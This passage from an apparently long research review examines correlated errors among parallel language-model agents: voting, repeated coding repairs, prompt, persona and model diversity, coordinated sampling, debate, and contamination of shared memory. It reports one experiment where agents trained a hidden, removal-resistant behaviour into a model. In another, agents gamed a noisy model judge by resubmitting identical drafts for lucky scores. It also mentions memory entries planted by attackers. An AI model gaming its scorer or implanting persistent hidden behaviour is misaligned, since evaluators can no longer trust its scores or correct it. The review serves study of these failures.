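| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 83% | 75.6% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 81% | 72.3% | 71.7% |

Voting hardly helped. It helped Llama the most, probably because Llama's runs varied more. Claude's ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions on 61% of the questions its vote got wrong, compared with 25% for Llama.

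Mehta got more out of the repeated runs by treating disagreement as a reason not to answer. When the agents answered only if three runs agreed, Claude, GPT-5 and Llama answered just 54 to 62% of the questions but got 87 to 88% of those right. Gemini gained almost nothing from this rule. Most of the remaining errors were on questions where the runs agreed on a wrong answer, so comparing identical agents cannot reveal them.

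Mehta contrasts these small gains with earlier experiments in which models answered without tools and voting added 5 to 17 points. Mehta suggests that an early wrong action commits an agent to a wrong course. This is plausible, but the experiments used different models and questions, and Mehta acknowledges that the data cannot establish causes. Some of the apparent correlation also comes from the scoring, because a program that rejects a correct answer for its wording rejects that wording in every run. On the hardest questions, about 30% of the answers consistently marked wrong were correct but worded differently, such as "Pasek and Paul" instead of "Pasek & Paul".

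### Coding agents that fail five times out of five

The same pattern is stronger in software work. In *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026), four models each tried five times to repair each of 50 bugs from open-source Python projects. Each run started with a fresh copy of the code, and a repair counted as successful only if it passed the project's tests.

GPT-5 submitted a repair in every run, and 44% of its repairs passed. If its failures were spread randomly across tasks, you would expect it to fail all five runs on about three of the 50 tasks, but it did so on 19. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 65% of the time. It passed all five runs on 27 tasks, when you would expect six. On most tasks, every model either passed all five runs or failed all five.

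These counts allow a rough estimate of ρ for GPT-5. If it had no chance of solving the 19 tasks and the other 31 were all equally hard, ρ would be about 0.5, and five runs would have an effective sample size of 1.7. Differences in difficulty among the 31 tasks would raise ρ, while a small chance of success on some of the 19 would lower it.

This measurement leaves little doubt that repeated runs fail on the same tasks, but it's harder to know why. Mehta argues that the agent misreads the bug report in the same way each time and arrives at nearly the same wrong repair. As evidence, Mehta reports that for GPT-5, the overlap in text was 0.27 between wrong repairs of the same bug and 0.01 between repairs of unrelated bugs.

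But two repairs of the same bug will usually change the same part of the program, so they should resemble each other more than repairs of different bugs, even if the agents understood the problem differently. Mehta also gives an average similarity of 0.29 for all GPT-5's repairs of the same bug, right or wrong. If both figures use the same measure, which seems likely, the wrong repairs were no more alike than the rest. A better comparison would check whether the wrong repairs fail the same individual tests.

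Some tasks may be beyond a model's ability, in which case agents could fail every time for different reasons. A faulty test that rejects correct repairs would produce the same result. All four models failed eight of the tasks in every run, and these explanations seem most likely for those eight. On each of another 16 tasks, only one model failed on all five submissions, so at least those tasks were not impossible.

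Mehta also tried two changes to the prompt, asking the agent either to explain the bug before editing anything or to write a failing test first. Neither noticeably raised GPT-5's success rate, although asking for a test first reduced the number of tasks on which all five submissions failed from 19 to 16. This suggests that haste is not the only cause of the failures. An agent that has misunderstood the bug can also write a test that confirms its misunderstanding.

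Agents can also share a mistake unrelated to difficulty. In another test, Mehta fixed each bug before the agent started but still gave the agent the original bug report. Every model changed the correct code in 60 to 90% of its runs. If five such agents all submit a fix, that is weak evidence that the code had a bug.

### Runs that differ and are still correlated

Two agents that take different routes are not necessarily independent. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compared 1,140 runs of six models on 19 tasks, such as retrieving data and scheduling. Repeated runs mostly used the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale where 1 means identical. The details they entered into those tools varied more, with a similarity of 0.69. For example, an agent might always search a calendar and then create an event, but use different search terms each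 time.

Final answers vary too. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) reports that when researchers repeated a question or changed the worked examples in the prompt, models changed their answer at least once on a large share of the difficult science questions in the GPQA test. Answers can vary like this even when the error correlation, ρ, is high. In the example with easy and hard tasks, three agents disagree about 31% of the time although ρ is 0.43. Disagreement on a task shows only that its failure rate is neither 0 nor 1. To estimate ρ, researchers have to repeat many tasks and compare their failure rates.

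Agents that word their answers differently may still keep finding the same facts. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Share More, Search Less*, ran 64 isolated copies of a Qwen3 model on the same competition maths problems. At regular intervals they extracted the intermediate findings and counted how many were new and how many another copy had already made. The longer the copies worked, the more duplicates they produced in each interval.

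This measures wasted effort rather than shared error, because many of the repeated findings were presumably correct. The number of duplicates depends on how similar two findings must be to count as the same. But the result shows that extra agents produce fewer new findings than their number suggests, even if they all reason well.

### Branch names, ray tracers and repeated research

Anthropic found conformity in its experiments with groups of agents, which it described in August 2026. In an early version of the fantasy-game project, all the agents ran on the same model and started at the same time. Of 30 agents, 18 created a branch in the code repository with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject.

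Anthropic also asked a group of agents to each create something impressive. More than half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents working on similar projects ran into similar failures.

These examples are anecdotes. Anthropic doesn't compare the agents with people given the same instructions, or say how many runs it looked through to find them. The ray tracers are weak evidence that the agents made the same choice separately, because those agents could communicate and may have copied one another. Choosing the same branch names also doesn't show that agents make the same mistakes. Still, 18 identical names out of 30 is hard to attribute to chance when an agent can choose almost any name.

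When agents make similar choices, they can do harm even if each choice is reasonable. In the C compiler project, 16 agents wasted work by all fixing the same kernel bug. Anthropic describes a similar problem with agents managing job queues on a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place about 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. This method might have got jobs through faster for one agent, but it failed because all the agents used it.

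Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than this, since they will have different contexts and won't all be Claude models. Varied prompts and different models may reduce the correlation, but by how much is a separate question.

Whole groups of agents can also repeat each other's results. Arcadia Impact gave groups of four to six Claude agents a research task and a score to improve. Agents within a group could read each other's findings, so comparing separate runs of the same task is a better test of independence than comparing agents within a run.

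In one task, the agents had to train a hidden behaviour into a model so that later training would not remove it. They reached the maximum score almost immediately, then built harder tests. When the researchers repeated the run with one fewer agent, the new group also noticed that the maximum score was too easy to reach, built harder tests and tried strategies equivalent to the first group's.

In another task, the agents had to collect evidence for a blog post claiming that Claude's opinions were spreading among AI safety researchers. A language model scored the drafts, and its scores varied at random. The agents discovered this and submitted the same text repeatedly, hoping for a lucky score. A second group, running on a different Claude model, did the same.

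Arcadia Impact concludes that its runs are "surprisingly reproducible", but it describes only these two reruns, so this evidence is also anecdotal. The tasks may also have pushed the agents in one direction, since anyone who wants a high score from an erratic judge has a reason to keep trying. It is harder to explain in this way why both groups working on the blog post chose the same main evidence. Each calculated what share of the code changes in Inspect, a software framework for testing AI models, had been written by Claude, although the researchers had never suggested this figure.

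## What makes parallel agents less alike?

Developers can make parallel agents less alike by varying the prompts or the models, or by coordinating the random draws. They can also let the agents communicate, which may help them divide up the work but may also lead them to copy each other.

### Different starting directions

Anthropic tried the cheapest remedy, a different hint for each agent, on an open research problem. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe teams of nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents. Each agent worked in its own isolated computing environment, and the team shared a forum for findings and a store for code. The agents had to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements of which chat replies are better. A server scored each attempt by the share of the performance gap that it recovered:

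PGR = (*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

Here *w* is the weak model's performance, *s* is the strong model's performance after training with the agent's method, and *c* is the strong model's performance after training on the correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23.

In the first team, each agent's prompt suggested a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using tools for examining a model's internal workings or giving some training data more weight. After five days and 800 agent-hours, the team's best method scored 0.97. The second team's agents received no separate directions. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), they "quickly settled on similar ideas" and made much less progress. They still reached almost three times the human score, or a little under 0.69.

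To measure the diversity of ideas, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as self-training, ensembles and data filtering. At each step they calculated the Shannon entropy of the families that the active agents were pursuing:

*H* = −Σ<sub>i</sub> *p*<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>i</sub>

*p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of agents working on family i. *H* is 0 bits if all nine agents work on the same family, about 0.9 bits if six work on one family and three on another, and about 3.2 bits if all nine work on different families. The team without separate directions soon concentrated on a few families, particularly self-training, while the team with separate directions stayed spread out.

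The team with a common prompt converged sooner and scored lower, but Wen and colleagues report only one team of nine for each condition. A team's score is the score of its best method, so a single lucky direction could account for much of the difference. The researchers calculated the confidence intervals for the entropy by resampling individual agents, but agents that read each other's posts are not independent, so a second team could differ by more than the intervals suggest. It's also unclear whether the agents with the common prompt had the same ideas separately or picked them up from the forum.

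Repeated attempts probably don't fully explain the 0.97 score, although the agents could submit as often as they liked and some kept whichever random seed scored best. The same method scored 0.94 on maths problems and 0.47 on coding problems, neither of which the agents had worked on while developing it.

Vague hints worked better than specific ones. In earlier trials, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas beforehand, and the agents did much worse with them. Many of the ideas didn't work in practice, and an agent committed to one could not easily change course. The pool was also heavily skewed towards self-training, which the team without directions had favored too. More rounds of sampling and debate reduced the skew but didn't remove it. A model asked for varied ideas may therefore still produce mostly its usual kinds, so it seems safer for a person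 to choose the directions.

### Different personas

A persona is a role that the prompt tells an agent to play. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of 2 to 16 agents that all had the same persona with groups whose agents had different personas. Both kinds of group used the same three small models. When the agents voted, different personas raised the score by 0.8 to 4.0 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and by 2.4 to 6.3 points on ARC, a set of school science questions.

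These gains are modest and come from few questions. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of 1/126, so each test probably had 126 questions, and a gain of four points would be five questions. The scores for single agents are also hard to compare with those for groups. One agent scored 50.8% on GSM8K, and a vote of two identical agents scored 86.5%. Two agents can only agree or tie, so voting alone cannot produce such a jump, and something else must have differed between the two conditions.

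Yang, Qu and colleagues explain the benefit of diversity with a model of "effective channels", or sources of evidence that don't repeat each other. If each new channel has a probability α of uncovering a missing piece of evidence, then after *K* channels the share of the original uncertainty that remains is at most:

(1 − α)<sup>*K*</sup>

With an α of 0.5, two channels leave at most 25% of the uncertainty and four leave at most about 6%. Adding agents reduces the uncertainty only if it adds channels, which is almost true by definition. It is harder to know how many channels a group has. The researchers estimate this number from how much the agents' outputs differ. The estimate is easy to obtain because it doesn't require the correct answers, but agents can also differ by making different mistakes.

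Their best-known result is that two diverse agents can match or outperform sixteen identical ones. Different personas alone were usually not enough. In four comparisons on GSM8K and ARC, two agents with different personas outperformed sixteen with the same persona only once, when the agents debated ARC questions. The sixteen did better in the other three.

### Different models

Using different models is a bigger change than rewording a prompt, but models from different companies still make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models on two leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On four-option questions, models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

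Models with the same architecture or provider tended to make more similar errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across different architectures and providers. A team made up of the best model from each company may therefore be less varied than expected.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, also found that changing providers makes little difference. On fairly easy questions, the error correlation among 15 models averaged 0.53 within a model family and 0.46 between families. On a harder set, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38.

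In another of Chen's tests, repeated samples of the best model were much more alike than answers from different models of similar accuracy, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.42. By the formula for effective sample size, three samples of the best model count for about 1.2 independent ones, and three different models count for about 1.6. Combining the answers of different models scored an average of 2.7 points higher than combining samples of the best one, with gains of 1 to 5 points across 60 random divisions of the data. On maths problems the gain was 2 points and could have been due to chance.

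This works only if the models are about equally good. Chen also formed all 455 possible teams of three from the 15 models. On average, a majority vote scored 10 points below the team's best member on hard questions and 2 points below on easier ones, because two weaker models can outvote a stronger one. In *Wavering Oracles* (2026), a test of seven models, the best model scored 95.3% and the most common answer scored 88.6%. Counting ties as errors explains only part of this difference, since the most common answer was right on 91.1% of questions without a tie.

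*Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) gives a simple limit for two models. If their average accuracy is *m*, at least one half, and their accuracies differ by Δ, then choosing between their answers can improve on the better model by at most:

(1 − *m*) − Δ/2

Two models that both score 80% could gain up to 20 points by working together. If one scores 90% and the other 70%, they can gain at most 10 points over the better one.

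### Questions that every model gets wrong

For larger teams, the limit depends on the share of questions that every model gets wrong, which Chen calls β. Any method that returns one of the models' answers, such as a vote or a router (a program that picks a model for each question), fails on all of these questions. Its accuracy therefore cannot exceed 1 − β, and it can improve on the best single model by at most that model's error rate minus β.

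Chen measured β on three kinds of questions, with different numbers of models:

| Questions | Models | Best single model | Best possible choice among answers | All models wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (MATH-500) | 67 | 83.6% | 94.8% | 17 of 330 |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 82.5% | 92.1% | 5 of 63 |
| Science, multiple choice (GPQA) | 52 | 84.6% | 100% | 0 of 130 |

Developers often look at the average correlation between pairs of models to decide whether a mixed team is worthwhile. But this number doesn't determine β once there are three or more models. Suppose two teams, each with models A, B and C, answer four questions:

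| Question | Wrong in the first team | Wrong in the second team |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nobody | A |
| 2 | A and B | B |
| 3 | A and C | C |
| 4 | B and C | A, B and C |

In both teams, every model gets half the questions wrong, and every pair fails together on one question in four. Independent errors would give the same rate, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But β is 0 in the first team and 25% in the second. Pairwise correlations measure how often two models fail together, and many patterns of failure among three or more models can produce the same pairwise rates.

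A vote can also fall far short of a high ceiling. In the first team, at least one model is always right, but if the wrong models agree with each other, the majority is right only on question 1. In the second team, the majority is right on three of the four questions, which is the best that any way of choosing among its answers could achieve. The first team is better if someone can check the answers, but the second is better if the models have to vote.

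Chen explains the measured values of β with a simple model. A share π of questions defeats every model, and on the rest each of the *m* models fails independently with probability *a*:

β = π + (1 − π)*a*<sup>*m*</sup>

As the team grows, the second term soon becomes negligible and β approaches π. If π is 5% and *a* is 20%, β is 5.8% with three models, and adding more cannot bring it below 5%.

Chen fitted a standard statistical model to the pairwise correlations. It predicted that all 67 AI models would fail together on about 2% of the maths questions, but they did so on 5.2%. The difference rests on just 17 questions, which would include any with a faulty answer key. But Chen found the same kind of excess on a second set of maths problems and on programming.

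The perfect ceiling on the multiple-choice questions, where at least one model got each question right, is misleading because one of 52 models will nearly always guess correctly. When Chen gave the models 79 of the science questions without the answer options, every model failed on the same 10. Most agents' work resembles this open format. For example, an agent looking for a bug isn't given four possible causes to choose from.

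Getting close to the ceiling is hard in practice. Chen trained several routers to predict which of 15 models would answer a question correctly. The best achieved about 9% of the possible gain, which could have been due to chance. GPT-5-mini, acting as a router with a description of each model's strengths, picked the same model for every question.

The ceiling applies only to methods that choose among finished answers. Agents that build on each other's partial results could in principle solve a question that each would have got wrong alone. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* reports that pooling two models' votes solves a negligible number of such questions, but pooling votes doesn't let one model build on another's work.

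### Coordinated random draws

Even agents with the same model and prompt can be less alike than chance would make them. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *QuasiMoTTo*, achieve this without changing the model or the prompt. Their method represents every text a model could write as a section of the line from 0 to 1:

1. The software divides the line among the possible first tokens, giving each a section as wide as its probability.
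2. It divides each section among the possible second tokens in the same way, and so on to the end of the text.
3. Each agent receives a number between 0 and 1 and writes the text whose section contains that number.

If every agent's number is random and separate from the others, this is ordinary sampling. QuasiMoTTo instead draws one random number Δ and spaces the *k* agents evenly from there, starting again at 0 when it reaches the end of the line:

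*u*<sub>i</sub> = ((*i* − 1)/*k* + Δ) mod 1

Because Δ is random, each agent's number is still equally likely to fall anywhere. Each agent therefore produces any given text with its usual probability, and only the relationship between the agents changes.

Suppose four agents are about to name the cause of the failing invoice test, and each has a 73% chance of writing "timeout" and a 27% chance of writing "lock". With ordinary sampling, all four write "timeout" more than a quarter of the time. With QuasiMoTTo, their numbers are 0.25 apart and the section for "lock" is 0.27 wide, so at least one agent always writes "lock".

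This spacing raises the chance that at least one agent succeeds. If each succeeds with probability *p*, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> with independent samples. Li and colleagues prove that no sampling method that keeps each agent's probabilities unchanged can exceed:

min(1, *kp*)

If each of ten agents has a 10% chance of being right, independent samples include a right answer 65% of the time, while perfectly coordinated ones always would. On four kinds of puzzles, including Sudoku and mazes, QuasiMoTTo came close to the limit set by perfect coordination. It needed 25 to 47% fewer samples than ordinary sampling to find a right answer equally often.

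The tests used models with about one or two billion parameters and answers of at most 280 tokens. It's uncertain how much of the benefit would remain for agents that write tens of thousands of tokens, because two long texts can express the same idea in different words. Li and colleagues acknowledge that long reasoning would require spreading samples over different solutions rather than different wordings. An agent's later text also depends on what its tools return, which the random draws don't control.

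Coordinated sampling also can't correct an error that the model makes in nearly every run. If only one run in a thousand would find the real cause of the invoice failure, five agents will find it at most 0.5% of the time, however the software spaces them. It doesn't make a vote more trustworthy either, because on average the same share of agents is still wrong.

### Does communication help or harm?

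Communication can make every agent more accurate without making the agents less alike. *Generalized Parallel Scaling with Interdependent Generations* (Dong, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a method called Bridge, which adds small layers to a language model so that several answers to the same prompt can share information while the model writes them. Before choosing the next token in one answer, the model can use its internal representation of the latest token in each of the others. It still produces several separate answers, unlike in Hogwild! Inference, where copies of the model work together on one solution.

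The new layers make the model 3 to 5% larger, and it then trains on maths problems with a reward for correct answers. With a 7-billion-parameter model, Bridge scored an average of 39.4% on seven maths benchmarks, compared with 37.8% for the same training without it. Dong and colleagues also ran the Bridge model with one answer at a time, which switches off the communication. On six of the benchmarks, it scored 29.4% this way and 31.3% when eight answers could communicate. This is good evidence that the exchange itself helps, because the model is the same in both cases.

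With Bridge, groups were more likely to contain at least one right answer and more likely to contain only right answers. But the texts became slightly more similar.

Agents that exchange finished arguments can do much worse than agents that work alone. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had ten copies of a model debate difficult questions for three rounds and then vote, and compared them with copies that each reviewed their own work in isolation. The debating copies used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens and were at best equally accurate.

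Bertalanič and Fortuna describe three ways in which the debates failed. Agents adopted the majority's answer uncritically in up to 85.5% of cases. Agents that had reasoned correctly changed their minds after reading the others' arguments in up to 70%. And the final vote discarded right answers that some agents had found, a loss of up to 32.3 points. These are the worst figures across three models and several settings, so a typical debate did less damage. Agents conformed a lot after reading just two other agents' arguments, and they conformed more when their first answers were more varied, so varied agents and open debate may not work well together.

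Training may explain the difference from Bridge. Bridge's training rewarded correct answers while the exchange was going on, so the model could learn which information to use. The debating models had no such training and no assigned roles. They also had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models may be less likely to adopt a majority's wrong answer. Five current frontier agents may therefore not behave the same way.

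In the persona experiment, Yang, Qu and colleagues also found that debate did worse than a plain vote on GSM8K at every group size. Giving the agents different personas made debate's shortfall smaller in most groups but didn't eliminate it. With sixteen agents, debate scored 83.3% with one persona and 88.1% with several, while a vote among agents with several personas scored 92.1%. On ARC, debate sometimes helped.

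Giving an agent more information can make it more accurate but make the group less accurate. *SpecLook* (2026) describes two models that answer questions about images. When the second model also received the first one's view of the image, it got 204 more questions right. But the number of questions that at least one model got right fell by 26, and the number that their combined answer got right fell by 33. The second model improved mostly on questions the first already got right, and it newly missed some that the first also missed.

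There is less evidence that communication makes agents specialize. In Anthropic's 45-agent search for vulnerabilities, agents with a forum came to focus on particular types of flaw, but there was no comparable group without a forum. The nine researchers also had a forum, but they converged when they weren't given separate directions. The difference may be that the researchers were all trying to raise a single score, so a promising post gave everyone a reason to try the same method, while agents searching for vulnerabilities have a reason to look elsewhere once a flaw has been reported.

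How agents find each other's results may also affect how alike their ideas are. In preliminary trials, Wen and colleagues got the best performance by copying all findings into every agent's workspace. Agents that had to search a central database usually typed a few keywords, so they found only what they already knew to look for. The researchers don't say whether copying the findings also made the agents' ideas more alike.

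*Wavering Oracles* recommends having models make their proposals independently and then settling the disagreements. In the invoice example, each of the five agents would write down a cause and its evidence before it could open the notes file. A's guess could not influence anyone's first answer, so the engineer would see whether B and D had found the lock on their own. But the agents may spend their first hour repeating each other's work.

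### When variety is worth its cost

Variety is most useful when a group needs only one good result and has a way to recognize it, such as the server that scored the nine researchers' attempts. Vague starting directions take almost no effort to add, so they are a sensible first choice for this kind of search, though the evidence comes from a single pair of teams.

Variety also helps with checking, because a reviewer that shares the author's misunderstanding will probably approve the mistake. A different model is a better reviewer than another copy of the same one, as long as it is nearly as capable. But Kim and colleagues found that correlated errors also affect evaluations in which one model judges another, so even a strong model from another company is not an independent check, and a test that runs the code is usually better.

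If nobody can check the answers, a mixed team is harder to justify. Its members may outvote the best model, and the user pays for all of them. Chen's results suggest using the best single model unless several models are about equally accurate.

Variety can cause problems when the agents must produce one consistent result, such as a program whose parts have to fit together. The engineer could give the agents different theories to investigate, then choose one diagnosis and have a single agent write the fix.

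## How does a wrong entry spread through shared memory?

Agents that start with different theories can still end up with the same wrong answer if they all read it in the same notes file. This can happen in ordinary use, when each agent writes down what it believes and relies on what the others have written.

### From a guess to an accepted fact

Suppose the company keeps the notes file from the invoice example for agents that start later. Agent A's wrong diagnosis could then spread like this:

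1. **Writing.** A records "Cause: time limit too short" without mentioning that this is a guess.
2. **Loss of source and conditions.** A program that condenses old notes turns the entry into a general rule, "Exports that time out need a longer limit." Readers can no longer tell who wrote it, about which test or on what evidence.
3. **Retrieval.** A month later, Agent F investigates a different export that has timed out. It searches the notes and finds the rule.
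4. **Action.** F doubles the time limit, and the export succeeds because it now waits long enough for the backup to release its lock.
5. **Apparent confirmation.** F writes, "A longer limit fixed the customer export too." The next agent finds two entries that agree.

F accurately described what happened, but its entry makes a wrong diagnosis look better supported. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes error propagation, in which a stored error affects what an agent does, from error reproduction, in which the error influences a new entry. Once F has written its entry, deleting the original rule no longer removes the error's influence. Rollback would also repair whatever agents derived from a bad entry, but *Always-On Agents* describes it as the rarest capability in the work it surveys.

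*MemDoctor* (2026) measured part of this process by altering values in the memory of a single model, Qwen3-VL-30B. The altered values raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points compared with control edits. At the end of the dialogue, 80% of the altered values were still in memory, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the altered record.

### Does repetition make the error worse?

Over a short run, repetition may add less error than the example suggests. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, had six agents share a store for six rounds and gave them invented facts, some of them false. They then repeated the runs without letting the agents read the store. With Claude Opus 5, proposed entries fell from 8.3 to 2.2 per run, so about three quarters of the proposals had depended on agents reading one another's entries.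 But false entries over 60 runs only fell from 28 to 27, and nearly all of them came from material the researchers supplied. This store accepted everything, so the experiment doesn't show what repetition does in a system that treats agreement as a reason to accept an entry.

Over a longer run, the effect can be dramatic. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied one agent that repeatedly answers questions from a store and adds its answers to it, while nothing is ever deleted. Suppose the store has *n* entries, a share *f* of them is false, and the agent's next entry is false with probability *g*. The expected change in the false share is:

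(*g* − *f*) / (*n* + 1)

The store therefore gets worse whenever the agent's new entries are false more often than the existing ones. The more false records an agent retrieved, the more likely it was to copy the falsehood, so new entries are false more often as the store's false share rises. This tends to push a store towards one extreme or the other. In 220 runs that began with 90% false records, most ended either largely clean or almost entirely false. Only 3.6% ended with a false share between about 31% and 51%, compared with the 20.6% expected if final shares were evenly spread. Runs that started with fewer false records split the same way. In a test with frontier models, false records took over the store in all 20 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

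These stores held mostly invented facts, which a model can't check against what it already knows. When the facts were real and models had only false records to read, they copied the falsehood 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% of the time for those they knew best. The agent also received records at random, and when Chen and colleagues instead ranked them by similarity to the question, the share of runs in which false records took over changed by 50 percentage points. The experiment is good evidence that a store can correct itself or collapse from the same starting point, but a company can't use it to estimate how likely its own store is to collapse.

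### False, outdated, misplaced and planted entries

An entry doesn't have to be false to mislead a reader.

| Kind of entry | Example in the invoice notes | Was it true when written? |
|---|---|---|
| False | "Cause: time limit too short" | No |
| Outdated | "The backup starts at 4 a.m.", before the company moved it | Yes |
| True only for another user or task | "Leave out cancelled invoices", which one user wanted for one report | Yes, for that report |
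| Planted by an attacker | A false instruction to send exports to a new address | No, but the attacker made it look true |

Checking facts when an agent writes them can catch the false diagnosis, but not the backup time, which was correct that day. Outdated entries resemble the stale reads that occur when agents work at the same time, except that weeks may pass between writing and reading. *Always-On Agents* warns that an old entry can override a fresh observation because nothing marks the entry as expired. Condensing the notes can make this worse by removing the exact date or identifier that a later agent needs.

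The rule about cancelled invoices may be the hardest to catch, because it stays correct for one report and does harm only when an agent applies it to another.

### Contamination without an attacker

*No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, April 2026) tested this kind of misplaced entry in two systems that serve several users. The study used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, throughout.

The first system, EHRAgent, writes code to answer questions about hospital databases. After each question, it stores a record with the question, the background knowledge it used and the code it wrote. For each new question, it retrieves the four most similar records to use as examples. The researchers tested it on two collections of patient data, MIMIC-III and eICU.

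The second system, MURMUR, simulates a workspace in the messaging program Slack. The agent sees the whole history of its conversations with all users, so it doesn't search a memory for similar records.

The researchers wrote 34 requests that were reasonable for one user but wrong for others. They paired each request with up to three later tasks, which the agent could complete correctly without it, and ran each pair three times. They compared the agent's behaviour with and without the first user's interaction in the shared memory. The requests were of three types:

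- **Semantic contamination** changes what the agent thinks a term means. One user asked for the most frequent lab tests and wanted microbiology cultures included. A later user asked for the most frequent lab tests without this addition, but the agent included the cultures anyway.
- **Transformation contamination** changes how the agent processes or presents a result. One user wanted the number of a patient's hospital visits reported only as "zero" or "nonzero". When another user asked for a different patient's number of visits, the agent answered "nonzero" instead of 1.
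- **Procedural contamination** changes the steps the agent takes. In Slack, one user approved of leaving out messages with links when counting activity, because they were usually automated. The agent then left them out when another user wanted all messages counted.

The table gives the share of runs that the first user's request contaminated, before and after the researchers introduced a cleaning step.

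| Data | Semantic | Transformation | Procedural | All types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III, no cleaning | 59% | 69% | 44% | 60% |
| MIMIC-III, cleaned | 28% | 47% | 41% | 41% |
| eICU, no cleaning | 89% | 67% | 64% | 71% |
| eICU, cleaned | 63% | 7% | 50% | 33% |
| Slack, no cleaning | 83% | 20% | 67% | 57% |
| Slack, cleaned | 0% | 7% | 7% | 6% |

The rates without cleaning show that ordinary requests can contaminate later work. They don't measure how often this happens in practice, because Yang and colleagues designed the requests to cause errors and made the later questions similar enough that EHRAgent would retrieve the relevant record. Some of the contamination was fairly harmless, such as an unwanted "Action item" line at the end of a summary. Each type had only three to seven requests per collection, so differences between the types may partly reflect which requests the researchers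 chose.

In the cleaning step, a language model rewrites the interaction before anything enters the shared memory. It keeps the main task and its solution, and removes the user's own definitions, formats and working methods. If it can't separate the two safely, it stores nothing.

Cleaning the records nearly eliminated contamination in Slack, where the shared memory consisted of conversation. It worked less well in EHRAgent because it cleaned the question and the background knowledge but left the old rule in the code. In one case, a user wanted only the size of the change in a patient's breathing rate, not its direction. The cleaning step removed that request from the question, but the stored code still subtracted the lowest value from the highest. A later user asked for the change from the first value to the last and received 26 instead of −1. The code was wrong for the first user too, since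 the range of all the values isn't the size of the change from first to last, so the record contained a programming error as well as a misplaced preference.

How much contamination remained depended partly on how closely the agent copied old code. MIMIC-III has 17 tables, and more than half of the questions require combining at least three. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent relied more on stored solutions there because new ones were harder to write. Rounding is often a single instruction that better cleaning could find and remove. But a working method can determine which tables the code combines and in what order, so there may be no single line to delete.

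Even the success in Slack may somewhat overstate how well the cleaning works, because many of the test requests asked for things the cleaning model had been told to remove. Its instructions listed rounding, reporting only the month, counting only unique items and answering "zero" or "nonzero" as examples. A company's instructions can't list every local rule its users will invent.

The errors were also hard for users to notice, because a wrong patient count looks like any other number, while a missing answer is easy to see. Without cleaning, 98% of the contaminated eICU runs that failed gave a wrong answer, and 2% gave none. In MIMIC-III, 41% of the failures gave no answer, probably because altered code was more likely to break in a complicated database.

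### Why readers don't catch the error

One explanation is that agents treat their memory as a record of facts. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) includes a category for agents that assume their memory is accurate without checking it. Trusting memory is often sensible, since it would save little work if every agent that read a note had to repeat the investigation behind it.

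Agents may follow a wrong memory even when they can work out the right answer. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) describes an agent whose memory linked the word "Tuesday" with doubling a number. The agent recognized that the answer to a new maths problem was 61, but answered 122 because the problem mentioned Tuesday. So a more capable agent may still make this mistake if it gives its memory priority over its own reasoning. This illustrative case doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

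A wrong record also makes a wrong answer look well founded. In *MemDoctor*, a model asked to diagnose its own failures found nothing wrong in two thirds of the cases with altered values. When told that its answer was wrong, it mostly attributed the error to the way it had answered, because the record it cited seemed to support the answer.

Agents answer more accurately when the shared memory also contains the true entry. Li and colleagues asked an agent questions that it could answer only from shared memory. When the memory held one relevant false entry and no true one, the agent repeated the falsehood 97 to 99% of the time, depending on the model. The facts were invented and the agent had no other source, which makes the result less damning. But the agent could have declined to answer, as it always did when the memory was empty.

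When memory held a true entry as well as the false one, agents gave only the false answer 15% of the time. Many other answers mentioned both, and when those are included, Qwen3.5-9B repeated the falsehood 60% of the time and Claude Opus 5 16% of the time. With three or more false entries and a single true one, agents gave only the false answer 42% of the time, so repeating a falsehood can make a true entry less protective.

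### One liar among four, and one witness among four

Anthropic ran two tests in August 2026 that show why making agents more sceptical isn't enough. The tests used direct reports and discussion instead of a lasting memory, but agents reading a shared memory also have to decide which claims to believe.

In the first test, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take. It couldn't observe the world itself, so it relied on reports from four scouts, which were scripted programs. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the agent could notice that one contradicted the others, but nobody warned it that a scout might be unreliable.

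As the scout lied more often, Mythos 5 kept making the right routing decision about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Newer models generally did better across four scenarios.

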